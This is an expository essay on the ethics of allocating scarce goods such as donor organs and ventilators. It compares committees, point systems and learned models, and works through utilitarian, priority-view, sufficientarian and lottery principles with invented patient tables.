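# Allocating scarce resources by algorithm and by committee: the ethics, and whether a learned system keeps the values it was given

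## Who decides who gets a scarce good?

Allocation is deciding who receives a good when there is too little for everyone who needs it. Markets allocate by price, but most societies reject that test for some goods, such as donated organs, intensive-care beds, subsidised housing and emergency aid, so an institution has to choose the recipients. The allocator is whoever or whatever makes that choice, and may be a committee, a doctor, a caseworker, a table of points or a computer model. Societies differ on where markets should stop. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Sanmay Das (2022) points out that US law forbids the sale of organs, while Iran has a market in kidneys.

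Quartz reported in 2018 that 114,554 people in the United States were waiting for an organ, 94,980 of them for a kidney. Only about 1% of people who die in the country are eligible to become donors, according to *Is it really a list?*, a page from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that built the national matching software. Invention often creates this kind of scarcity. Until dialysis machines existed, nobody had to choose which patients with kidney failure would live, because the disease killed nearly all of them. In *Tragic Choices*, Guido Calabresi argued that the better a society becomes at producing new goods, the more scarcity it is likely to face, according to a 1978 review in Kirkus Reviews.

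Many of these goods are also indivisible, meaning that dividing them destroys most of their value. The political theorist Jon Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, takes his examples from the Bible. Solomon's order to cut the disputed child in half would have treated both women equally but left them with nothing. The soldiers at the crucifixion divided most of Jesus's clothes into four shares but cast lots for his coat because it had no seam. Half a kidney is similarly useless, so an allocator who insists on equal shares can't give a kidney to anyone.

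An allocator cannot avoid the choice by declining to make it. Surgeons have four to six hours to transplant a heart or lungs, and 24 to 36 hours for a kidney. If nobody names a recipient in that time, the organ is lost, and a person it would have saved may die. Elster notes that patients can also die during a long selection process who would have survived a quicker one. Even drawing lots involves choices, because somebody has to decide to hold the draw and whose names go into it.

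### Principle, rule and case

Three decisions determine who gets a scarce good. First, an institution has to choose a principle, such as helping the sickest or saving the most years of life. It then has to turn that principle into an allocation rule, a stated procedure for ranking or selecting recipients, often by giving each candidate a score. Finally, someone has to apply the rule to an actual person by gathering the facts, entering them and acting on the result. People at this last stage often have discretion to depart from the rule in a particular case.

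Agreeing on a principle leaves much of the ethics to be settled when the rule is written. Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, quote Elster's example of a transplant programme that has agreed to allocate kidneys efficiently. In practice that usually means giving each kidney to the patient least likely to reject it. But the programme could instead try to maximise the years that patients live free of dialysis, which would favour the young, or to minimise the cost of treatment, which would favour people able to return to a paid job. All three rules can be called efficient, but they pick different patients.

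### One organ offer, step by step

In the United States, committees decide both the principle and the rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets transplant policy, fills them with volunteers, who include transplant professionals, doctors, patients, donor families and members of the public. According to the US government's infographic *The Organ Transplantation System*, a committee identifies a problem, investigates options, drafts a proposal, takes comments from the transplant community and the public, revises the draft and sends it to a board of directors for approval as policy. The process can be very slow. In December 2014 the network overhauled its kidney rule to give patients whose immune systems would reject most organs priority for the rare kidneys compatible with them, and to direct the best kidneys to patients likely to live longest.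 The chief technology officer of UNOS told the makers of PBS's *This website makes organ transplants in the U.S. possible* that the comment process had taken about ten years.

When a donor dies, the local organ procurement organisation enters the donor's blood type, body size and other medical data into software that searches the pool of registered candidates and produces a "match run", a new ranked list for each donor and organ. The criteria vary by organ. For hearts, UNOS's *How we match organs* lists medical urgency, distance from the donor hospital and whether the patient is a child. Ethnicity, gender, religion and financial status play no part in the matching.

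Clinicians then decide whether to accept the organ. The procurement organisation sends the offer to the transplant team of the first patient on the list, and the team has one hour to accept or decline, weighing the condition of the organ, the condition of the patient and the logistics. If the team declines, the offer moves down the list. The patient may never know, because transplant centres have no duty to tell patients that they have turned down an organ on their behalf, according to *Organ allocation* (2025), a guide from the procurement organisation LifeSource. Clinicians also decide who enters the pool, because a patient joins only when a hospital's transplant team judges that a transplant is the right treatment.

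UNOS says it "does not decide who gets an organ". This seems a fair description of its software, which applies criteria that other people set. But everyone else involved could say something similar. The committee never meets a patient, and the transplant team judges whether an organ suits one person without comparing that person with the next on the list. The system as a whole selects some patients over others every day, although nobody in it looks at two patients and freely chooses between them.

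"Algorithm versus committee" covers several comparisons. One is whether a committee should set the rule's weights by argument or a computer should infer them from data. Another is whether people or computers are better at ranking candidates under weights already agreed, and computers have been better at this for some time. In 2000 the kidney specialist Michael Rees took home crates of patient files to look for pairs of patients whose willing but incompatible donors could be swapped. He found none, and he and his father, a computer scientist, then wrote a program to do the searching. A third comparison is between the transplant team's judgment about an offer and a model's forecast of how the patient would fare. Success in one comparison is poor evidence about the others, so a program's ability to sort 90,000 candidates without error does not establish that it should choose the criteria for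 sorting them.

### The human bodies

Policy committees such as the OPTN's set general rules in advance. They debate how much urgency should count against waiting time, and leave others to find out which patients come first as a result. Case panels compare particular candidates, using their names or at least their files, and talk until they agree on whom to take, as a committee of citizens in Seattle did for dialysis in the 1960s. Front-line staff (caseworkers, admissions officers, ward doctors) mostly meet people one at a time, so their ranking may exist only in the pattern of whom they helped first.

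Institutions mix these bodies with one another and with formal rules. Homelessness services in most of the United States try to serve the most vulnerable people first, and Das notes that they identify those people sometimes by a score and sometimes by the case officer's judgment. Pies and Viebranz describe the same mixture as common wherever institutions use points, because officials keep some discretion for unusual cases that the points handle badly.

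### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is a fixed point rule. People choose the criteria, attach a weight to each, and add up:

score = (weight for urgency × urgency) + (weight for waiting time × waiting time) + …

In a points system, whoever has the highest total comes first, and no computer is needed. The US Army used points to decide which soldiers went home first after the Second World War, counting length of service, danger and family dependents. Israel has ranked applicants for public housing by points for dependents and current living conditions. Elster describes how it then held separate lotteries, with the best housing offered in the lottery for applicants with many points.

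The other three kinds are learned systems, whose internal settings come from data. A model that predicts outcomes uses the records of people an institution has already served to find patterns that link their characteristics, and the help they received, to what happened to them. For a new household, it might estimate the chance of still being housed in a year, both with and without a place in a housing programme. The records show each past household under only one of these conditions, so the model has to estimate the other. Das warns that the estimates will be weakest for types of people who seldom received a given service, and that human behaviour in these fields is hard to predict in any case.

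A forecast is also not yet a ranking. Take three households with invented figures:

| Household | Chance of being housed without help | Chance with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| C | 75% | 90% | 15 points |

An allocator with one place to give could choose the person who would be worst off without it, the person who would be doing best afterwards, or the person who would gain the most. Das finds all three principles in use. Services for homeless people mostly favour the worst off, some selective schools admit the pupils who will finish strongest, and battlefield triage goes by the size of the gain. A model's predictions are the same whichever principle is used, so someone still has to choose one. The UK's liver scheme, for instance, ranks patients by predicted gain in survival.

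Unlike the outcome model, which predicts what happens to people, a model fitted to moral judgments predicts what people approve of. Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland showed volunteers pairs of imaginary patients who differed in traits such as how much they drank and whether they had had cancer, and asked which of the two should get the only kidney, a type of question called a pairwise comparison. The researchers then used an algorithm to find a pattern that would reproduce the answers, which they could use to choose between patients no volunteer had judged. Quartz reported that the model favoured younger and healthier patients, as the volunteers had. Das describes a variant in which each stakeholder builds a model of their own views and the models' choices are then combined by vote.

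Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest of the four. Their makers first train them to continue text from an enormous body of writing, then to give answers that people rate highly. A user describes the candidates in ordinary words and gets back a choice or a ranking. Nobody has set a weight for age or urgency. If the model has something like these weights, a researcher can estimate them only by giving it many cases and studying the answers.

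### Local justice

Elster named the study of how institutions distribute particular goods "local justice". His 1993 chapter, *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources*, defines local justice as "the allocation by institutions of scarce goods and necessary burdens". The definition includes burdens because a draft board deciding who must fight faces much the same problem as a hospital deciding who gets a kidney. The word "local" distinguishes it from theories such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice, which aim to judge a whole society. A kindergarten and an immigration office each develop their own rules, and what seems fair in one may seem absurd in the other.

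Elster wanted to describe and explain how institutions allocate scarce goods, so he set out to list every principle they actually use. Pies and Viebranz sort his list into a few families. Some principles are egalitarian, such as equal shares, lotteries and taking turns. Others are based on time (queues, waiting lists, seniority) or on status, which includes age, sex, residence and much else. The last family is based on how badly a person needs the good, how much they would gain from it, or what they have done to deserve it. Hardly any institution uses only one principle, and Elster called mixtures the "virtually exceptionless rule".

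Describing how institutions allocate scarce goods does not show that their methods are right, and some of Elster's cases count against the institutions he describes. According to the publisher's summary of his *Local Justice*, adoption agencies applied the same strict tests to would-be parents of handicapped and minority infants as to parents seeking the babies most in demand. They excluded single people, working wives, low-income families and anyone over forty, which made the hardest-to-place children less likely to find a home. Das adds that a series of decisions can leave one group badly off everywhere, even if each decision is defensible where it was made.

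Das brings local justice to computer science because he thinks the field took its goals too readily from economics. Programmers tend to maximise total welfare, or the welfare of the worst off, or the product of everyone's welfare, while real institutions often do none of these. He proposes four questions that the designers of any allocation system should answer:

- How do we define and measure a good outcome, including a fair one?
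- How do we predict the outcome for different people under each possible allocation?
- How do we find the best allocation overall within the limits that fairness sets?
- What incentives does the system create, and how might people manipulate it?

Alvin Roth (1993), in a review of *Local Justice*, thought that Elster had given too little attention to incentives. He cited US rules that gave transplant candidates credit for time on the waiting list. Doctors responded by listing unborn fetuses, who could collect waiting time while many of them were not yet suffering from their defective organs. The rule had not changed, but it now produced a different allocation because doctors had changed who was in the pool.

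Das's list leaves open who is entitled to answer the question about good outcomes. A committee can claim some authority to do so from its membership and public consultations. A learned system's authority has to come from the people whose outcomes, decisions or opinions went into the data, and it has that authority only if it reflects them or something better.

Do the same ethical standards apply to a committee and a computer system when they make the same decision? And can a learned system preserve human values well enough to make the ethical choices that the people it represents would have made?

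## What do utilitarian and priority-based principles tell an allocator to do?

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) review eight principles and group them by the value behind them: maximising total benefit, favouring the worst off, rewarding social usefulness, and treating people equally, usually by a lottery or a queue. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, though an allocator can still use it alongside others. They call it flawed if it gives weight to something irrelevant, such as who could reach the hospital fastest, a problem that remains when the principle is combined with others.

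They also deny that doctors can avoid the choice by relying on "medical need", because a medical forecast alone does not determine who should come first.

### Four patients and one organ

Suppose that four patients need the same organ, that the forecasts are exact, and that D has waited longest. These are invented figures.

| Patient | Age | Years left without the organ | Years left with it | Years gained |
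|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 27 | 25 |
| C | 58 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 16 | 15 |

Four allocators who agree on every medical fact choose four different patients because they follow different principles. The one who wants to gain the most years of life chooses B. The one who treats the sickest first chooses C, who will otherwise die in about ten weeks. The one who gives priority to the youngest chooses A, and the one who follows the queue chooses D.

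### The most lives or the most years

The simplest utilitarian principle is to save as many lives as possible. For something reusable, like a ventilator, this comes to ranking patients by:

lives saved per week of use = (chance of survival with treatment − chance without it) ÷ weeks of treatment

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, shows how the number of lives saved depends on patients' chance of survival and how long they need treatment. Among patients who will all die without ventilation, treating ten with a 20% chance of survival saves two on average, while treating ten with an 80% chance saves eight. A hospital can save three times as many patients if each needs a ventilator for two weeks instead of six. Subtracting a patient's chance of survival without treatment from their chance with it lowers the rank of people who would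 recover anyway.

The philosopher John Taurek doubted that the number of people saved should count. In Savulescu's adaptation of his example, a coastguard can reach only one of two lifeboats before a storm, one carrying a single sailor and the other carrying five. Taurek would toss a coin, because that gives all six an equal chance. Savulescu replies with John Rawls's test of choosing a policy without knowing who you will be. People who don't know which boat they are in have a five in six chance of rescue if the coastguard goes to the larger group, and one in two if he tosses a coin. This is a good argument for adopting the policy before anyone sails, but a weaker answer to the man alone in his boat, who knows where he is and now has no chance of rescue.

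Counting lives doesn't help choose among the four patients, since one organ saves one person whoever gets it. A utilitarian can instead count the life-years each allocation gains, but this can conflict with saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Saving the 20-year-old gains 60 life-years instead of 30, but saves two fewer lives.

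US states weigh lives saved and years of life saved differently. According to *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, New York's ventilator guidelines aim to get the most patients out of hospital alive, while Colorado's also adjust for patients' other illnesses to save more years of life. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (March 2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues proposed putting survival first and comparing years of life only between patients with similar chances of survival, because doctors in an emergency have little time or information.

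They accepted the harsh consequence that doctors may take a ventilator from a patient without consent if a new patient has a better prognosis. Keßler and Krumpal (2025) note in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* that this is unlawful in some European countries.

Some hospitals withhold effective treatment even without a pandemic. Huesch (2012), in *One and done?*, quotes the head of paediatrics at a Johannesburg hospital where staff did not ventilate babies weighing under 1,000 grams. About a third of those babies survived without help, and the doctor thought ventilation could easily double that number. A utilitarian can defend such a rule only if using the ventilators for other babies saves more of them.

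### Quality of life and disability

Many health economists count the quality of the years as well. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a rating of health, where 1 is perfect health. The UK's National Health Service has used a measure that rates moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten years with that impairment count as 8.5 QALYs. Allocation by QALYs aims for the largest total, regardless of who receives them.

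John Harris, a British philosopher who has criticised this method for decades, argues that it discriminates against old people, disabled people and people with rare, expensive diseases. The World Health Organization's related measure, for example, equated a year of life with blindness to roughly 0.6 of a healthy year, as Persad and colleagues described it in 2009. If B were blind, B's 25 years would count as 15 by that measure, no more than D's, even if B wanted to live just as much.

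Harris thinks the length and quality of a life do not determine how much it is worth saving. *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* (Harris, 2020) restates a principle from his earlier book *The Value of Life* that all of us who wish to go on living value "the rest of our lives" equally, whether we are 17 or 70. If each person's wish to live counts equally, each should have an equal chance of treatment.

That view has difficult implications too. Savulescu points out that it would give an equal chance of a heart to a baby with trisomy 18, which causes profound intellectual disability and very often death in childhood. He also thinks no reasonable person would give equal consideration to a permanently unconscious patient. Harris could answer that an unconscious patient no longer wants to go on living, but a newborn baby doesn't have that wish either.

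Utilitarians can answer much of the objection by changing how they use quality of life. Savulescu sees a strong case for giving equal consideration to people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, because they report being as happy as others once they have adapted. Emanuel and colleagues left quality of life out of triage because collecting the information would take too long and using it raises ethical and legal problems.

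Leaving it out does not make disability irrelevant, since some disabilities also reduce the chance of surviving treatment. Allocators may also be wrong about the outcomes. About half of children with Down syndrome are born with heart defects, but a study that Savulescu cites found only 26 patients with the syndrome listed for a heart at major US paediatric centres between 1992 and 2020. Their outcomes were comparable to those of other children. Doctors had selected these 26, so others might do worse, but the results do not support a general assumption that a heart would be wasted on a child with Down syndrome.

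### Sickest first

Some allocators rank people by how soon they will die or suffer serious harm without the resource. Emergency departments do this, and US transplant policy has given urgency great weight when allocating hearts and livers. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen called the idea behind this the "rule of rescue" and wrote that "our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed". Defenders of this approach add that healthier patients may recover without help, or live long enough for another organ or a new treatment to save them.

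Giving priority to the sickest patients has an obvious drawback, since they often do badly even with treatment. C would gain six years from an organ that would give B 25. An allocator could address this by also considering prognosis, but Persad and colleagues call the principle itself flawed because it ranks people by how sick they happen to be now. In about ten months D will be as close to death as C is today. If organs are always scarce, an allocator who saves C now and D later will have to refuse somebody else then.

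Treating the sickest first is easiest to defend when the shortage is brief. On a busy night in an emergency department, it may save everyone, because the other patients can wait. But patients passed over for an organ may never get another chance. The principle also gives doctors an incentive to cheat. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres temporarily altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to obtain organs.

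### Youngest first and the fair innings

Ranking people by age can serve either a utilitarian or a prioritarian purpose. Keßler and Krumpal class it as a way to save the most years, because young people usually have more left. Persad and colleagues class it as a way to favour the worst off, because people who die young have had the least life. Savulescu separates the two reasons by comparing a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years. Saving the younger patient gains no extra years, so anyone who prefers it must care about how much life each has already had. Savulescu calls this reason "desert", although the younger patient has done nothing to earn the treatment.

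Critics call any such preference for younger people age discrimination. Persad and colleagues reply that age is unlike race or sex because everyone who is 65 was once 25, and that a prudent person planning a whole life would want better protection early, to improve the chance of reaching old age. This reply is most convincing for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime, because someone who is already 65 when the rule begins gets lower priority without ever having had its protection.

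Fear of being accused of discrimination can also stop allocators from using age openly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people in the UK believed that age limits for ventilators would break discrimination law, though others disputed this. Savulescu says that doctors used "frailty" instead, which in practice stood for the patient's chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life.

A strict youngest-first rule would put infants before everyone else. Persad and colleagues think this is wrong, because a 20-year-old has a developed personality and has begun projects that death would cut short. They would give the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. They also cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought an adolescent's death worse than an infant's because it frustrates the investments that the adolescent and others have made. Their view may well be right, but it favors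 people who have already lived longer than an infant, so concern for the worst off cannot explain it.

Under Harris's "fair innings" argument, everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have had a reasonable span of life, which he first put at about 70 years. After that, they lose their equal claim. This gives no reason to favor any of the four patients, who are all under 70 and would still die before 70 with the organ. The economist Alan Williams proposed ranking people by how far short of a normal lifespan they would fall without treatment. With 70 as the norm, A would fall short by 42 years and B by 28, so A would come first.

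### The priority view

Ranking people strictly by sickness or age means that a tiny gain for the person at the top can take precedence over an enormous gain for the next person. The priority view, or prioritarianism, holds that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller gain to someone worse off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991, starts from an example by Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the handicapped child, and moving to a suburb would help the healthy child by a larger amount. Parfit gives the children these levels of well-being:

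| | Healthy child | Handicapped child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is higher. A prioritarian first passes each person's well-being through a function f and then adds up the results:

value of an allocation = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + …

Here x₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, x₂ the second's, and so on. The function f always rises, since more well-being is better, but it is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly. If f is the square root, the suburb still scores higher, at 8.00 against 7.63. If f(x) is −1/x, which flattens out faster, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 against −0.151.

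A hundred pounds usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and a utilitarian can take that into account. The curve describes the extra weight a prioritarian gives to people who are worse off, not the diminishing benefit of money or medicine. Parfit's numbers already measure the benefit, so a rise from 9 to 10 helps a person exactly as much as a rise from 99 to 100. A prioritarian still thinks the first rise matters more.

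Prioritarians need not value equality in itself. Parfit argued that people who do value it in itself face the "levelling down objection", because they must think it is in one way better if the better off lose what they have, even when nobody gains. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people who could have either 1 and 10 units of a resource or 1 each. A strict egalitarian picks 1 each. In transplantation, the equivalent would be to throw the organ away so that no patient gets more than another. A prioritarian sees nothing good in this, because it harms others without helping the worst off.

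Many philosophers compare people's lives as a whole when they decide who is worse off, which *Health, priority to the worse off, and time* calls the complete lives view. If each year of life counts as one unit of well-being, the four patients compare as follows:

| Patient | Lifetime without the organ | Lifetime with it | Gain if f(x) = √x | Gain if f(x) = −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 38 | 0.87 | **0.0094** |
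| B | 42 | 67 | **1.70** | 0.0089 |
| C | 58.2 | 64.2 | 0.38 | 0.0016 |
| D | 51 | 66 | 0.98 | 0.0045 |

The organ goes to B under the square root and to A under −1/x. B would gain two and a half times as many years as A, so A should get the organ only if A's years count, on average, more than two and a half times as much as B's. They count 1.28 times as much under the square root and 2.64 times as much under −1/x.

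No function of this kind ranks C or D first, because the organ would take B from 42 years to 67, a range that contains the whole gain for D (51 to 66) and for C (58.2 to 64.2). The priority view therefore narrows the choice to two people. Choosing between them depends on how strong the priority should be, which medical evidence cannot settle. Persad and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that justice "does not specify how much more is to be given to the deprived person". A utilitarian faces the same arbitrary choice. Adding up the years unchanged means using f(x) = x, which sets the strength of priority at zero, and that also needs defending.

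The result also depends on how "worst off" is defined. If the allocator counts only future years and uses −1/x, C ranks first by a wide margin. Applying the priority view can then give a result close to sickest-first.

Risk poses a further problem, which most early discussions of the priority view ignored, as David McCarthy observes in an article on what exactly the view is. He defends the key idea behind the view but argues that the view itself fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds. Risk can change which of the four patients an allocator chooses. Suppose that A's 14 years are an average: A has a 50% chance of dying in surgery and a 50% chance of living another 28 years. An allocator who applies −1/x to A's average lifetime of 38 years still chooses A. One who applies it to each possible lifetime, 24 and 52 years, and then averages the results finds that A's gain falls from 0.0094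 to 0.0053, and chooses B. Doctors always work with chances, so anyone who puts the priority view into practice has to choose between these two methods.

### Having enough, and having earned it

Sufficientarians care whether people have enough, not how they compare with one another. In the version Kuppler and colleagues set out, a person should receive a good if they would fall below a minimum without it. This works well when there is enough to bring everyone up to the minimum, but otherwise the allocator needs a further rule for choosing among the people below it.

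One answer is to bring as many people as possible up to a minimum threshold, such as having enough to survive. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) describe ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the units were shared equally, each person would get four and everyone would die, while giving five each to eight people would save eight.

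The difficulty for a sufficientarian is choosing the threshold. If the aim is for people to live to 65, the organ could achieve that for B or D, but any benefit to A would not count, because A would still die at 38. If the aim is for everyone to live to 30, only A falls short. A sufficientarian can reply that some thresholds are not arbitrary, such as the five units that keep a person alive. But length of life has no such natural threshold below the limits of the human body.

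Principles that reward contribution select people for what they have done or will do. Persad and colleagues use "instrumental value" for future contributions and "reciprocity" for past ones. During the Second World War, a US committee gave the new drug penicillin to soldiers before civilians and considered how quickly each man could return to duty. Emanuel and colleagues put health workers first for Covid-19 treatment because other patients depend on them, and said this did not make the workers "more worthy".

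The danger is that allocators will reward whatever they admire. Kuppler and colleagues add that people disagree about what deserves a reward, and that many contributions depend partly on luck, such as inborn talent. Persad and colleagues would apply the principle narrowly. They would use instrumental value only when a person is needed for the emergency at hand, so funeral directors might get priority for flu vaccine in a pandemic but not for intensive-care beds. They would limit reciprocity to people who made serious sacrifices and are hard to replace, such as past organ donors. If D had once donated a kidney, that would be a reason, unrelated to years of life, to favour D.

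Past benefits may also count against a patient. The American Medical Association's ethics council holds that an earlier transplant should not affect a patient's priority for another, because only current need and prognosis matter. Huesch disagrees. When two patients have similar needs, he would favour the one who has never had a transplant, so that more people get at least one.

### Why most schemes combine principles

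Each principle ignores something nearly everyone thinks relevant. Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough, and *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reduces the conflict in transplantation to one between favouring the worst off and maximising total benefit. When Persad and colleagues wrote, the US points systems gave the most weight to waiting time for kidneys and to urgency for hearts.

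The complete lives system combines youngest-first (modified to favour adolescents and young adults), prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries. In public health emergencies, it adds instrumental value. It leaves out sickest-first and queues, which its proponents consider flawed. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute these verdicts.

An allocator can combine principles by ranking them or by balancing them. If youngest-first always comes before prognosis, A gets the organ even if it would give A only one extra week. Persad and colleagues prefer balancing, which allows B's larger gain to outweigh A's youth. But they give no weights, and they describe their system as a framework, not an algorithm. A and B both fall in the age range the system favours, so prognosis seems to favour B, although two people could apply the framework carefully and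 disagree.

This vagueness may be unavoidable. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* argues that a theory combining health maximisation with need cannot settle every comparison between two allocations, but can exclude bad options and let a society choose among the rest through its collective commitments. The priority view similarly excluded patients C and D and left someone to choose between A and B.

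Institutions sometimes combine principles without admitting it. Persad and colleagues describe doctors who left ill or old people off waiting lists that were supposed to be first-come, first-served, or who claimed that a transplant would harm a patient when their real reason for denying it was a poor prognosis. Persad and colleagues would rather have the principles stated openly so that people can argue about them.

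### Does it matter who applies them?

None of these formulas has a term for the allocator. If a committee and a computer choose the same patients, with the same side effects, neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian has a reason to prefer one to the other.

Committees and algorithms have different side effects. Emanuel and colleagues expected that taking ventilators away from patients would be extremely traumatic for clinicians and that some would refuse. A committee may take too long, or a computer may be easier to manipulate with false data. These are reasons to care who decides, but only because of the consequences. Parfit distinguishes things that are good in themselves from things that are good as a means, and on both the utilitarian and priority views a committee is good only as a means.

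Utilitarians and prioritarians can still disagree about which allocator is better, because both kinds of allocator make mistakes. Suppose a computer's errors cause ten people to die at 28 instead of 38, while a committee's errors cause fifteen people to die at 58 instead of 68. The computer's errors lose 100 years of life and the committee's lose 150, so a utilitarian prefers the computer. A prioritarian who uses −1/x prefers the committee, because its errors affect people who have already lived much longer. A prioritarian who uses the square root prefers the computer.

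Hertweck and colleagues think allocators should also check whether a system's departures from its ideal distribution, which no real system achieves, fall more heavily on some social groups than on others. Two systems could lose the same number of years, from people with equally long lives, while one spreads the losses evenly and the other imposes nearly all of them on one ethnic group. The utilitarian sum would be the same for both systems, and so would the prioritarian sum. Like those sums, though, this test examines results, and it applies to a committee as much as to a computer.

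Someone who values a fair procedure in itself will see mistakes differently from utilitarians and prioritarians, who would want to correct a mistaken ranking however fairly the committee had reached it. Parfit imagines people who openly try to distribute something equally and fail through no fault of their own. If they wanted equality only to avoid favouritism, they have no reason to correct the result, since they favoured nobody.

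Persad and colleagues say that for an allocation system to be legitimate, the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise it. They also require just results, because a fair procedure cannot make an unjust allocation just. The formulas don't include these requirements, but a published scoring rule could meet them as well as a committee could.

The best case for a committee is that the principles don't settle how strongly to favour the worst off, how to trade lives against years, or whether quality of life should count. Somebody has to decide these questions, and a committee's public authority may entitle it to do so. But if it settled on −1/x, neither utilitarianism nor the priority view would give it a further right to choose between A and B in person. The margin between A and B is so small that overestimating A's survival by one year would send the organ to the wrong patient, and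 both views would leave the choice to whoever makes less harmful mistakes.

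## When should chance or a queue decide?

When two patients are as close as A and B, the allocator could also draw lots. The philosopher John Broome thinks fairness can require this even when one patient has a slightly better case than the other. Queues are more familiar and also avoid comparing people, but they favour whoever can join early.

### Broome's argument for lotteries

Broome's argument in *Fairness* (1990) starts from the idea of a claim, a duty owed to a particular person that the good should go to them. Many reasons for giving someone a good are not claims. Emanuel and colleagues would treat health workers first because other patients depend on them, but that reason is not a duty owed to the workers. Need does not always create a claim either. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour they have helped in the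 past may owe them one, but most people with onions do not.

The argument then runs as follows:

- Fairness requires an allocator to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims get more, and weaker claims still get some.
- Nobody can divide an indivisible good in this way. One person gets the whole kidney and the others get nothing.
- A lottery can still treat people in proportion to their claims, because the allocator can match each person's chance to the strength of their claim.
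- An allocator should therefore hold a lottery when it is important to be fair and the claims are equal or roughly equal.

Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes the rule for setting the chances as a formula:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims

If Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, she should have a two-thirds chance of getting it and he should have one-third.

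### Should weaker claims get a chance?

Broome's idea of fairness is purely comparative, so if two people have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. Piller accepts this strange result and explains that Broome treats fairness as one good among several. Saving a life usually matters more than perfect fairness, so the doctor should give someone the kidney. Parfit's levelling-down objection still applies, because Broome has to say that wasting the kidney would be better in one way.

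The philosopher Brad Hooker argues against the idea that a weaker claim should get any chance at all. Suppose a dose of medicine could save either your life or my little finger, and a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger. A weighted lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine while you die. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give you the medicine without a lottery.

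Piller agrees about the finger but thinks Broome can agree too. A weighted lottery is a fair procedure, but its result may be unfair, and the allocator has to compare the two. If the claims would give chances of 51% and 49%, reducing the weaker claimant's chance to zero is a serious loss, while a win for that person would hardly be unfair. At 90% and 10%, the unfairness of a win for the weaker claimant may outweigh the loss of a 10% chance. Piller concludes that a weighted lottery is fairer overall only when the claims are similar.

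This leaves the allocator to judge which claims are "similar", but Hooker's alternative is also hard to accept. If two people with exactly equal claims should each have a 50% chance, it is hard to believe that one of them should have no chance if their claim were very slightly weaker. A utilitarian might reply, correctly, that it scarcely matters who wins when claims are so close, but for the same reason a lottery between them would sacrifice almost no benefit.

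Other critics, James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, argue that nobody can work out the chances, because nobody knows how much more an arm should count than a finger. Sharadin replies that the allocator needs to know only the relative strength of the claims, which is sometimes obvious, as when two people will both die without the medicine. He adds that if we often can't measure claims, then we often can't be fair, but it doesn't follow that fairness requires something else. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an allocator who has to set the chances.

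The four patients' chances of getting the organ depend heavily on how we measure their claims. Piller points out that people might have a claim to a reasonably long life or just to medical treatment, and that age affects the strength of the claim only in the first case. The table gives each patient's chance under three measures, with the average number of years gained per organ.

| How the allocator sets the chances | A | B | C | D | Average years gained |
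|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to years gained | 17.9% | 44.6% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 17.6 |
| In proportion to years short of 70 without the organ | 41.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 18.8% | 14.6 |
| Equally, because all four need treatment | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 14 |
| No lottery: B always gets the organ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25 |

Even the lottery weighted by years gained gains 7.4 fewer years per organ than always choosing B, and that loss is more than C would gain from a transplant. Anyone who holds this lottery must think that giving A, C and D a chance is worth losing those years.

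### Does a chance you lose satisfy anything?

Broome wrote that a chance gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that a chance gives the losers anything. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. The allocator could hand everyone a can opener, then decide who gets the can. Each person would want an opener, since the can is useless without one, but it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they had received openers. Henning thinks chances are similar, in that they are worth having only while you might still win.

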